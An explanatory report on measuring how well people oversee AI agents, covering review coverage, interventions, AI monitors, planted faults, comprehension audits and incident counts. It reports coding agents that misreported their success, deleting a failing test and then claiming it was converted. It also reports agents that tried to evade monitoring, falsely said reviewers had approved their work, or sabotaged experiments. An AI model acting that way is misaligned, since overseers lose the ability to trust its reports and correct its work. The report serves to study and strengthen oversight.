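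OpenAI has used Epoch AI's categories differently, to sort the tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write) that its coding agents process. It found that agents' use grew in every category between January and August 2026. In January most of this use was for research and infrastructure code, and since then technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown notably. High-level planning still accounts for a minimal fraction of the tokens that agents write. That offers limited reassurance, because a count of tokens will always make decisions look like a small part of the work. An agent may need a million tokens to build an experiment and twenty to recommend cancelling it.

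### Agent time, spending and computing power

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this is 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour day of human work, including time from agents running in parallel and from the subagents that other agents start. Three agents that each spend eight hours on a failed approach add as much to the figure as three that each spend eight hours finishing a useful experiment, so it does not mean that agents do three-quarters of the research. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects, and its data cover most but not all of the agents' use.

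Running time has an advantage over output for measuring oversight because each person has a fixed number of hours to watch agents. A rising ratio therefore means people can follow a smaller share of what the agents do, unless better tools make up the difference. OpenAI also tracks how many researchers run four or more agents at once, and that number is increasing. An average does not show how unevenly this burden is spread. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. An organisation looking for people who can no longer keep up with their agents should start with that tenth.

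Spending figures also give the computing share of R&D spending, one of Chan and colleagues' metrics. It draws on the economic reasoning that when machines take over work from people, money moves from wages to machines. Assuming a researcher costs $2,000 a day, $600 of agent use is 23% of the combined cost and $7,000 is 78%. Counting only the computing that agents use, as here, keeps larger training runs out of the calculation. But price changes can distort the share. If the price of a token halves and the researchers use the same number, the 23% share falls to 13% even though the agents are doing just as much work.

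The third measure in Anthropic's September report is how the company divided the computing power it used between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. Wheatley quotes Anthropic as saying it included the measure because computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A data centre's use of chips and electricity is harder to misstate than a rating of who led a task. Anthropic cautions that safety research generally needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the split does not show how much effort goes into safety.

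One week is also a short sample. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a new class of model, after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Astra's share of the total therefore dropped from roughly 25% to 11% in a week, though the total barely changed. A company that reported a single week each quarter could report either share, depending on the week it chose. A quarterly average would be more reliable and would remove the temptation to choose a flattering week.

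### Asking the staff

Surveys can collect information that logs cannot, such as whether people feel they still direct the work, or what they would have done without AI. They are much less reliable for measuring how much AI has sped up that work. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

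The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't show how agents affect developers' speed now. The developers' misjudgment is the more lasting result, because they had just finished the tasks themselves and still thought the tools had sped them up.

When METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement, more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR considers its estimate of the effect a likely lower bound. The refusals also matter for monitoring oversight, because a team that will not do a task by hand for a study may be slow to take it back from an agent after a failure. A manager can ask the team directly which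 tasks it would be unwilling to do without AI.

METR has also estimated time savings without surveying people. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then compared these estimates with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. METR treats these as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to the agent, so they leave out work it would not have helped with. The method is easy enough to repeat every month, and a steady bias would affect the trend in estimated savings less than their level.

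One problem with surveys is that their questions can be ambiguous. "How much more productive are you?" might mean how much faster someone finishes a given task, or how much more their work is worth. The two answers differ if, for example, AI helps someone build a dashboard in an afternoon but nobody needs it. METR (2026) surveyed technology workers and asked about speed and value separately, defining value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

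In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its automated research posed little risk. METR noted in its review that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In a sample that small, a single answer can change the average considerably. In a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, estimated productivity gains ran from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Without the highest answer, the mean would have been about 115%. METR also objected to how the questions were framed and, given its own experience of how poorly people judge such things, concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

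A larger survey followed in March 2026, when Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the survey is "mostly capturing vibes" and corresponds to no particular definition of a productivity gain. Surveying more people does not solve this problem if they each interpret the question slightly differently.

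Other figures for the same company suggest how large the exaggeration could be. Engineers merge eight times as much code, and researchers believe they produce four times as much. Yet in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not consider its research to be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up only about twofold. These figures cover different months and measure different things, so they need not agree, but a board that saw only the first two would greatly overestimate the company's pace.

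### Exposure to the risk

These measures all record exposure, meaning how much work there is in which people could lose oversight, not whether they have lost it. The billing team's work would rate 4 on Epoch AI's scale, because an agent completed most of each change from a short request and a person approved it. Another team, whose reviewers trace every payment through the code and send back one change in five, would get the same rating. Both teams might also report an AI share of 95%, the same number of agent-workdays and the same spending.

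A low AI share does not prove safety. A bank could have AI write only 10% of its code, but that 10% could include the rules that decide which transactions to block. If AI writes 95% of a company's test scripts and 20% of its payment system, a rise to 60% in the payment system deserves attention even if it barely changes the company-wide total.

A company can use this breakdown of the AI share to decide where to make the more expensive measurements. If it can afford four comprehension audits a quarter, the obvious candidates are high-stakes tasks that have recently moved from 3 to 4, because the people in charge have just stopped making the decisions themselves and may still remember how to make them.

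## Measuring how much of AI's work people review

Two teams may use AI to write the same share of their code but review it very differently. GitHub and similar code-hosting services record who opened each pull request, how many lines it changed, which accounts reviewed it and when, and every comment reviewers left on particular lines. These records show part of the difference between teams, and an organisation can use them to calculate review coverage, review depth (how much attention each reviewed item received) and review speed.

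### Coverage, depth and speed

Coverage is the share of merged pull requests that someone other than the author reviewed. A common measure of depth is the number of line comments per thousand lines changed, counting only reviewed pull requests. Speed is the number of lines changed divided by the time between opening and approval.

| Pull request | Lines changed | Reviewed by a colleague | Line comments | Time from opening to approval |
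|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | Yes | 4 | 90 minutes |
| B | 300 | Yes | 2 | 60 minutes |
| C | 3,500 | Yes | 0 | 5 minutes |
| D | 1,000 | No | – | – |

Review coverage is 75% of pull requests and 80% of lines. Review depth is 1.5 comments per thousand lines, based on six comments on 4,000 lines. Pull requests A and B together received 12 comments per thousand lines, while C received none. C was also reviewed at 42,000 lines an hour, which is faster than anyone can read. The team should therefore report large changes such as C separately, because the averages don't show that nobody read it.

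Code hosting services do not record how long reviewers spend reading a change. The time to approval is only an upper limit, because it includes meetings, lunch and waiting in a queue. It can show that nobody read a change properly, but it cannot confirm that anyone did. A longer average could mean more careful reviewers or a backlog, so a more useful indicator is the share of merged lines that reviewers approved faster than a person could read them.

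Comments are also an imperfect measure of review, because a reviewer can read everything and find nothing to comment on, or comment only to ask for a variable to be renamed. They still carry some information. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release.

Whoever calculates these figures has to decide in advance what to count and keep those rules fixed. Bodkin and colleagues leave out reviews by bots and by the author, count at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, and ignore anything more than eight weeks after a pull request opens. The time limit stops older changes from looking better reviewed just because people had longer to comment on them. It also means a quarter's figures are not final until eight weeks after the quarter ends, which is slow for an early indicator. A company could use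 a two-week limit instead, provided it recalculates its past figures the same way.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations. They included every public repository of 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects of 45 larger organisations. These repositories had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. They compared the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026 with a baseline of the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use.

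They identified AI-written changes from markers in commits, the accounts of known coding agents, and the names that some tools give to their branches (separate working copies of the code). They found these signs in no pull requests in the baseline quarter and in 17% by the second quarter of 2026. They put 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters in a separate group, which they call fleet operators.

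| Group | Coverage, early 2024 | Coverage, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Coverage of changes without detected AI use stayed close to 80%, but their comment rate fell to 46% of the baseline. The comment rate for changes with detected AI use was 36% of the same baseline in June 2026.

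Coverage of the very high-volume accounts has been below 30% since February 2026. Part of the decline is due to repositories that joined the sample later. Among the 332 repositories active in every quarter, coverage of these accounts fell less, to a quarterly median of about 40%. The researchers did not classify what the accounts submitted or assume that AI wrote it, and some of it may be routine updates that need little review.

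The high-volume accounts still affect total coverage, and their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Coverage across all three groups, calculated from the study's monthly counts, fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, it was 77% at both dates. An organisation that excludes automated accounts to clean its data could therefore miss nearly all of the decline.

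The gap in review coverage between changes with and without detected AI use is less certain, because it depends on how coverage is averaged. When every pull request counts equally, coverage of AI changes is typically about eight percentage points lower. When the researchers instead averaged across repositories, weighting each by its number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared, with both groups at 78% in June 2026. A few busy repositories with many AI changes and little review can pull down the first average, so the gap may reflect which projects use AI heavily rather than how reviewers treat AI code. The weighted average better reflects what a typical developer experiences, though the first is still more useful for tracking how many changes go in without review.

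The fall in comments per line has several possible explanations besides inattention, including growth in the size of pull requests. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments per change fell 24%, from 1.45 to 1.10. Longer changes therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in comments per line. Some of the extra lines may need little reading, because the study counts automatically generated files and code copied from other projects. If the extra lines are ordinary code, reviewers are giving each line less attention.

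The group without detected AI use contains some AI code, because some tools leave no trace by default and a common way of merging changes erases the markers of AI use. The comment rate in this group had already dropped to 72% of the baseline by October 2025, when less than 3% of merged changes showed signs of AI use. Undetected AI use might explain that drop, but so might something unrelated to AI, and the study has no data for the 18 months between the baseline and October 2025. People may also comment less when an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems.

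Growth in the sample explains little of the fall, since comment rates in the repositories active throughout had also fallen to 52% and 36% of the baseline by June 2026. It is harder to know how far the results apply elsewhere, because the researchers selected organisations whose AI use was visible, and open-source projects differ from the private work of AI companies.

Comments per line can fall without reviewers doing less work. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If each line received 0.46 times as many comments, the total number of comments would be about 1.3 times as high (2.83 × 0.46). Reviewers could be doing 30% more work while each line gets less than half the attention. For people and changes with detected AI use, the same calculation gives a total about 1.1 times as high (3.02 × 0.36).

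These multiplications combine figures with different bases. The 2.83 is a median across 337 regular contributors and covers all the code they submitted, whereas the 0.46 pools reviewed and merged changes from thousands of authors. The results therefore illustrate what may be happening but do not measure anyone's workload. A company can avoid the mismatch by calculating comments per reviewer and comments per thousand lines for the same team. If comments per reviewer rise while comments per thousand lines fall, the reviewers probably need more time or less code. If both fall, the reviewers may have stopped paying attention, and giving them more time may not help.

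### Supervising agents while they work

Pull-request records start when the agent has finished. While it is working, a person can approve each action, interrupt it or take over. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions.

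Experienced users approve fewer of the agent's actions by hand, but they also interrupt it more, so an indicator based only on approvals would miss part of their oversight. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two trends do not prove that the people who turned on automatic approval are the ones who interrupt more. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

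Requiring people to approve every action may not be much of a safeguard. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, or people may click without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges the second possibility, which it calls approval fatigue. A company therefore learns little about oversight from a high approval rate unless it also knows how many of the requests people should have refused.

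Interruptions are easier to interpret if the company records the reason for them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. It classified another 7% as cases where the user already had enough help to carry on alone. So only some interruptions are corrections, and users might interrupt a faster agent less often even if it made just as many mistakes.

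Interventions per hour of agent work would be easier to compare over time than the share of turns interrupted, because turn length can change. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. One interruption in a 45-minute turn is less supervision than one in a 25-minute turn, but both count as one interrupted turn.

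Supervision also tends to be lighter on more complex tasks. Anthropic examined actions by agents that its customers had built and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes it less practical to approve each one. Claude classified the actions and could not see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere, so the true levels may be higher.

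Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled over the same period. OpenAI instead measures the share of tasks with any intervention. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, that share was over half. This figure does not distinguish one hint from twenty corrections. It also leaves out failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody intervened.

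The second measurement in Anthropic's September 2026 report is agent oversight, which the company defines as "our ability to oversee and intervene in actions that AI agents take" on its systems. Wheatley says the company measures this because agents now pass dozens of tasks to subagents. Someone who approves the original request may see none of the work that follows.

Under Chan and colleagues' definitions, the ability to intervene counts as oversight capacity, which can be high while achieved oversight is low. For example, a company may be able to stop any agent within seconds but have nobody watching who would know when to stop one. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor this measurement and the others. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest available proxy for staff understanding, but note that people can correct an agent by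 reacting to failed results, without understanding its code.

### Why interventions fall

Anthropic's figure fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, which could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer of them. In the made-up figures below, every intervention corrects one mistake.

| Per session | Before | After, if the AI improves | After, if people pay less attention |
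|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the agent | 9.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Share that people notice | 60% | 60% | 37% |
| Interventions | 5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mistakes left in the work | 3.6 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

The mistakes left in the work fall in one case and rise in the other, so the second measurement should be the number of mistakes per completed task that people find after the session. The retrospectives that Chan and colleagues propose would provide this number if the company linked each mistake to the session that produced it. They would also record how long each mistake took to find. This matters because people have not yet found all the mistakes from the most recent months, so those months always look better than they are.

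A company that cannot wait for faults to surface can have an engineer who was not involved closely examine a random sample of finished sessions each month. If the engineer finds fewer mistakes as interventions fall, the agent has probably improved. The sample should include sessions with no interventions, because these could be either the agent's best work or work that nobody watched. The same engineers should use the same checklist each month, so that a change in their standards does not look like a change in the agent.

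The agent's success rate may not work as the second measurement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A Claude judge counted a session as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. If users stop noticing mistakes, they make fewer corrections, so the intervention rate falls and the success rate may rise even if the agent's work has not improved.

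The agent's own account of its work is not reliable enough either. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one case, an agent deleted a failing test that it could not convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. A user who read only that summary would have had no reason to intervene.

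### Whether review by another AI counts

Coverage also depends on who counts as a reviewer. An AI system now reads every proposed change at Anthropic, so coverage there is 100% if AI reviews count, and could be far lower if only human reviews do. Bodkin and colleagues track AI reviews separately and exclude them from their coverage figures.

The practical reason to count AI reviews is that people no longer read everything. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one wrote. The researcher thinks people were still reading the code a model generation or so ago. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without getting tired, and it can find things that people miss. The bugs behind Anthropic's past incidents had all reached production despite whatever checks existed at the time,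 and its AI reviewer would have caught a third of them.

The same argument applies to live supervision. Claude Code's auto mode uses automated checks instead of a person's approval. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, which they will not do carefully. But he points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion. Whether that is acceptable depends on the actions, because deleting a production database is much worse than deleting a draft.

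AI already routinely reviews the work of agents inside AI companies. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe AI monitors as the main oversight of these agents and note that developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. They want independent evaluators to test, among other things, whether the monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents, whether they would detect an agent acting outside its authority, and whether the monitors can be trusted.

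Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding unless someone has shown that such review is adequate. They accept AI review as an additional control, and accept AI critiques that help people review. But they point out that the control systems are also code, which people need to understand before they can rely on it. In their view, approval without comprehension is meaningless, so adding another approver that nobody understands does not solve the problem.

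Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind those past incidents, so its analysis of them is mainly evidence about how well AI reviews people's work. A Claude reviewer may share the blind spots of a Claude author and so catch a smaller proportion of the faults in AI-written code. A company can test this by measuring the reviewer's catch rate separately for code written by people, by the same model and by a different model.

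Conditions may also be getting worse for AI monitors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties that make such review possible are weakening. Zhang found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and some agents in the study falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. A company should therefore take its data on AI approvals from the reviewer's log, not from a summary by the agent that did the work.

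This disagreement is partly about the purpose of review. If review is only meant to catch faults, an AI reviewer should count for as much as its measured catch rate justifies, and more evidence could bring the two sides closer. But if review should also ensure that somebody understands the system, even a perfect catch rate isn't enough, because the whole team could still be ignorant of how its software works. Since oversight requires both understanding and control, there is a good case for counting AI review towards control only.

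An organisation can report human and AI review separately instead of choosing whether AI review counts towards coverage. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in a month, of which a person reviewed 450, only an AI system reviewed 500, and 50 had no review. The team could truthfully report 95% coverage if it counts AI review, or 45% if it doesn't. If it publishes all three counts each month, readers can see work moving from human review to AI-only review even while combined coverage stays at 95%. The team can also check the 500 AI-only changes for faults that the AI reviewer missed and for code that nobody on the team can explain, starting with any that affect payments or security.

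## Testing whether people understand the work and catch faults

Records of review activity, such as the falling comment rates in open-source projects, show how much reviewers did but not how many faults they caught. The escaped-fault formula includes a catch rate, which can be calculated only if someone knows where the faults are. An organisation can plant faults itself, or wait for real ones to surface and trace them back to the review they passed.

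Understanding has to be tested separately, because people can produce working software that they don't understand. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. After accounting for each student's tool and background knowledge, the researchers found that how well the code worked barely helped predict how well the student understood it. With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood less of it, so a manager who judged them by their output could not have told them apart. The study used a single 50-minute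 task, so it is weak evidence about professionals who maintain a system for years.

### Planting faults

Airport security has an established way to measure a catch rate. Threat Image Projection software adds fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of real bags. When a screener flags one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). At the US Transportation Security Administration, a screener who identifies less than a target percentage of the images in a month may have to retrain, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), US Senate testimony by Grover, a director of the Government Accountability Office.

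A software team could do much the same. An engineer who is not reviewing that month adds a fault to an ordinary change. On the billing team, the fault might be a retry that charges a card again after a slow response. The engineer blocks merging so the fault can't do harm, then puts the change in the review queue. Once the reviewer has approved or objected, the engineer reveals the fault and removes it. The catch rate is the share of planted faults that reviewers find.

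The share of faults people catch depends on how rare the faults are. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a simulated baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

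Specialists at work also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of the cases they saw. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The 14 missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single sitting, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the second round was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

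Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct a hasty answer. The effect may not be the same size in code review, because reviewers can usually withdraw an approval before a merge and reading code differs from looking for a gun in a bag. Measuring a catch rate by giving reviewers twenty changes, half of them faulty, would still be unwise, because they would probably catch a larger share of the faults than they do in their normal work.

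A team therefore has to trade realism against precision. The team in the earlier example merges 283 changes a month, about three of them faulty. If it plants four faults a month, the share of faulty changes rises from 1% to 2.4%, and after a quarter the team has 12 results. A catch rate near 60% would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Planting 40 faults a quarter would reduce the margin to 15 points, enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30%, but more than 5% of changes would be faulty. Small teams can keep planted faults rare and pool their results with other teams. They could instead report a rolling 12-month figure, but it would respond slowly to a sudden decline.

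The kinds of fault a team plants also matter. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, and mixed in extra trials that had a known target and gave feedback. The extra trials helped the students find the real targets. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that the students' attention had shifted towards the features of the familiar target, and that they did not inspect more of the display. If a team always plants missing input checks, its reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at finding double charges.

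Testers at US airports develop harder tests once officers consistently discover the old ones, according to the TSA's web page *Covert Testing*. A software team that replaces its planted faults should first have someone rate the difficulty of the new ones, because a lower catch rate might otherwise only mean that the faults are harder.

Planting faults is better justified as a way to measure review than as a way to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. The measurement is useful only if someone collects the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the audit behind part of Grover's testimony, found that airports' data on projected threats were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. The TSA also ran covert tests in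 which role players tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Tests by an independent contractor indicated that the agency's own results probably overstated how well its screeners performed. A company that plants faults and grades its own reviewers could also overstate their performance, so it should have an outsider repeat some of the tests.

The direct cost is modest. If each fault takes two hours to write, track and remove, 12 a quarter take three working days.

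### Tracing faults back to their review

Chan and colleagues propose retrospectives that trace real mistakes back to the review they passed, which can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant in a test. A company can do this for random samples of pull requests, analyses of experimental data and logs of how people monitored training runs, recording how much AI helped with each review. It then reports, for each level of severity, the share of outputs with a defect and how long the defects took to find.

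The made-up figures below count serious faults in 300 changes. They include only faults that were found during review or within 90 days of merging, so that older and newer changes are comparable.

| Review received | Changes | Faults found in review | Faults found later | Apparent catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Quick | 150 | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| None | 50 | – | 2 | – |

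The carefully reviewed changes have the most known faults, at 8 per 100. People choose risky changes for careful review, and careful reviewers find faults that would otherwise stay hidden, so the higher rate does not mean that careful review makes code worse.

Undiscovered faults make the apparent catch rates too high, but planted faults can help correct this. If the same reviewers catch 40% of planted serious faults, then the eight real faults they found in review suggest that the reviewed changes contained about 20. The team knows of 16, so about four may still be in the code. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

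Chan and colleagues suggest that if defects become more common while the level of oversight stays the same, the work may need more oversight than before. In the example, the sign would be more faults among changes that received equally careful review. If the overall defect rate rises only because fewer changes get careful review, the organisation is supplying less oversight. Comparing each row from quarter to quarter helps distinguish these cases.

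Most of the effort goes into tagging outputs and tracking their defects. People also have to agree on what counts as a defect. This is fairly simple for code but not for a scientific analysis, whose flaws people may discover long after publication. Tests designed around human mistakes may miss more of the mistakes AI makes, which would make its work look better than it is.

### Examining people on their own work

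A team can have a good catch rate and still be unable to explain or repair its system. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test for this directly in a meeting similar to a thesis defence. The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who have spent enough time inside it to learn how its systems work. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may span hundreds of commits and many pull requests, but one person or team is responsible for it.

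The auditors study the code, design documents, results and development history without telling the contributors. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that the contributors have little time to learn what they should already know. The contributors spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.

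For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer the auditors' questions, but no single person has to know everything. The contributors need a deep understanding of the design, implementation and process they followed, and good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They do not have to explain an AI model's behavior beyond what the field understands. Follow-up questions are an important part of the audit. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team explains its architecture well enough and fails only when the auditors probe further.

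| Result | Grounds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate answers on every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or one left by a departing expert | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | A critical gap, or weak understanding of an important part | Work on the contribution and releases that depend on it stop until the team has fixed the problem |
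| Unable to assess | The meeting did not happen in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until the meeting takes place |

A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no disciplinary action or poor performance reviews, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know. If an expert leaves, the people who keep building on that expert's work have a limited time to show they understand it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

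As of October 2026, no frontier AI developer had run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, in which two external auditors would work full time for about three months after two weeks of onboarding. They estimate that the pilot would take 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (about 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's (about 7 per audit). The company would respond to the findings but would not commit to stopping any work. The auditors would each grade every audit separately before comparing notes, with a target of at least 90% agreement.

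If the pilot found few gaps, it could mean that the staff understood their work or that the audit was poor at finding gaps. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the pilot could not distinguish between these explanations. Including a few volunteers who had never worked on the contribution they had to explain would partly solve this, because if they passed, the audit would clearly be too easy.

Quizzes require fewer resources. Balepur and colleagues had a language model write 12 questions about each student's code. Some tested recall by asking which of two equivalent snippets appeared in the code. Others asked what a snippet was for or how the page would behave if the snippet changed. Two students who tried a sample of the recall questions without seeing the code did worse than chance, so the wording did not reveal the answers.

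*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked students to recall one line of the code they had just submitted. Of those who had worked without AI, 85% recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. An engineer can understand a system without remembering its exact lines, so asking what would happen if the code changed is probably a better test for professionals. An auditor can also follow up on vague answers, which a quiz doesn't allow, but a team could run a quiz every month.

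### How many audits are enough

A company that audits too few contributions can easily miss a widespread problem. Suppose a fraction *f* of contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *f* of passing, so the probability that all of them pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability *P* of finding at least one failure is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

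Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives the number of audits needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 10% of contributions would fail, testing 22 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9, rounded up). Bodkin and colleagues calculate *n* for several other cases.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
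|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 10% of a company's contributions would fail an audit, and it can run only four random audits a quarter, it has a 34% chance of finding a failure in a given quarter. Over a year of 16 audits, the chance is 81%. Random audits on this scale can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but are slow to detect a limited one.

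The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 80% of them, a true failure rate of 10% looks like 8%, and the company needs 28 audits instead of 22. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, but contributions from the same team will tend to pass or fail together, so 22 audits spread across the company reveal more about it than 22 audits of two teams.

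Finding one failure does not show how common failures are. Failures may also exist even when audits find none. If 22 random audits all pass, a failure rate of 10% or more is unlikely, because at such a rate all 22 would pass less than 10% of the time. At a failure rate of 3%, they would all pass about half the time.

Auditors can find problems sooner by choosing contributions that look risky, such as code nobody commented on. But the failure rate among those contributions will usually be higher than across the company, and it will change whenever the auditors change how they choose. Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting random and risk-based audits separately, because only the random ones show a reliable trend.

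### Counting incidents

AI companies can also count the incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert real work, for example by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating test results or hiding what it has done. The number recorded is the number that occurred multiplied by the share detected, so a rise can mean either that agents are causing more incidents or that monitoring has improved. Suppose agents cause 40 incidents in one quarter and the company detects 25% of them, so it records 10. If it records 20 the next quarter, agents may have caused 80 incidents under the same monitoring, or they may have caused 40 again while the monitoring improved enough to detect half.

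If the company has kept the previous quarter's logs, running the new monitoring system on them can help show whether a rise in incidents comes from better detection or worse behavior by the agents. If the new system finds about 20 incidents where the old one found 10, better detection explains the rise. The company should also divide the count by the hours that agents worked, because twice as many agents will cause twice as many incidents even if they behave no worse.

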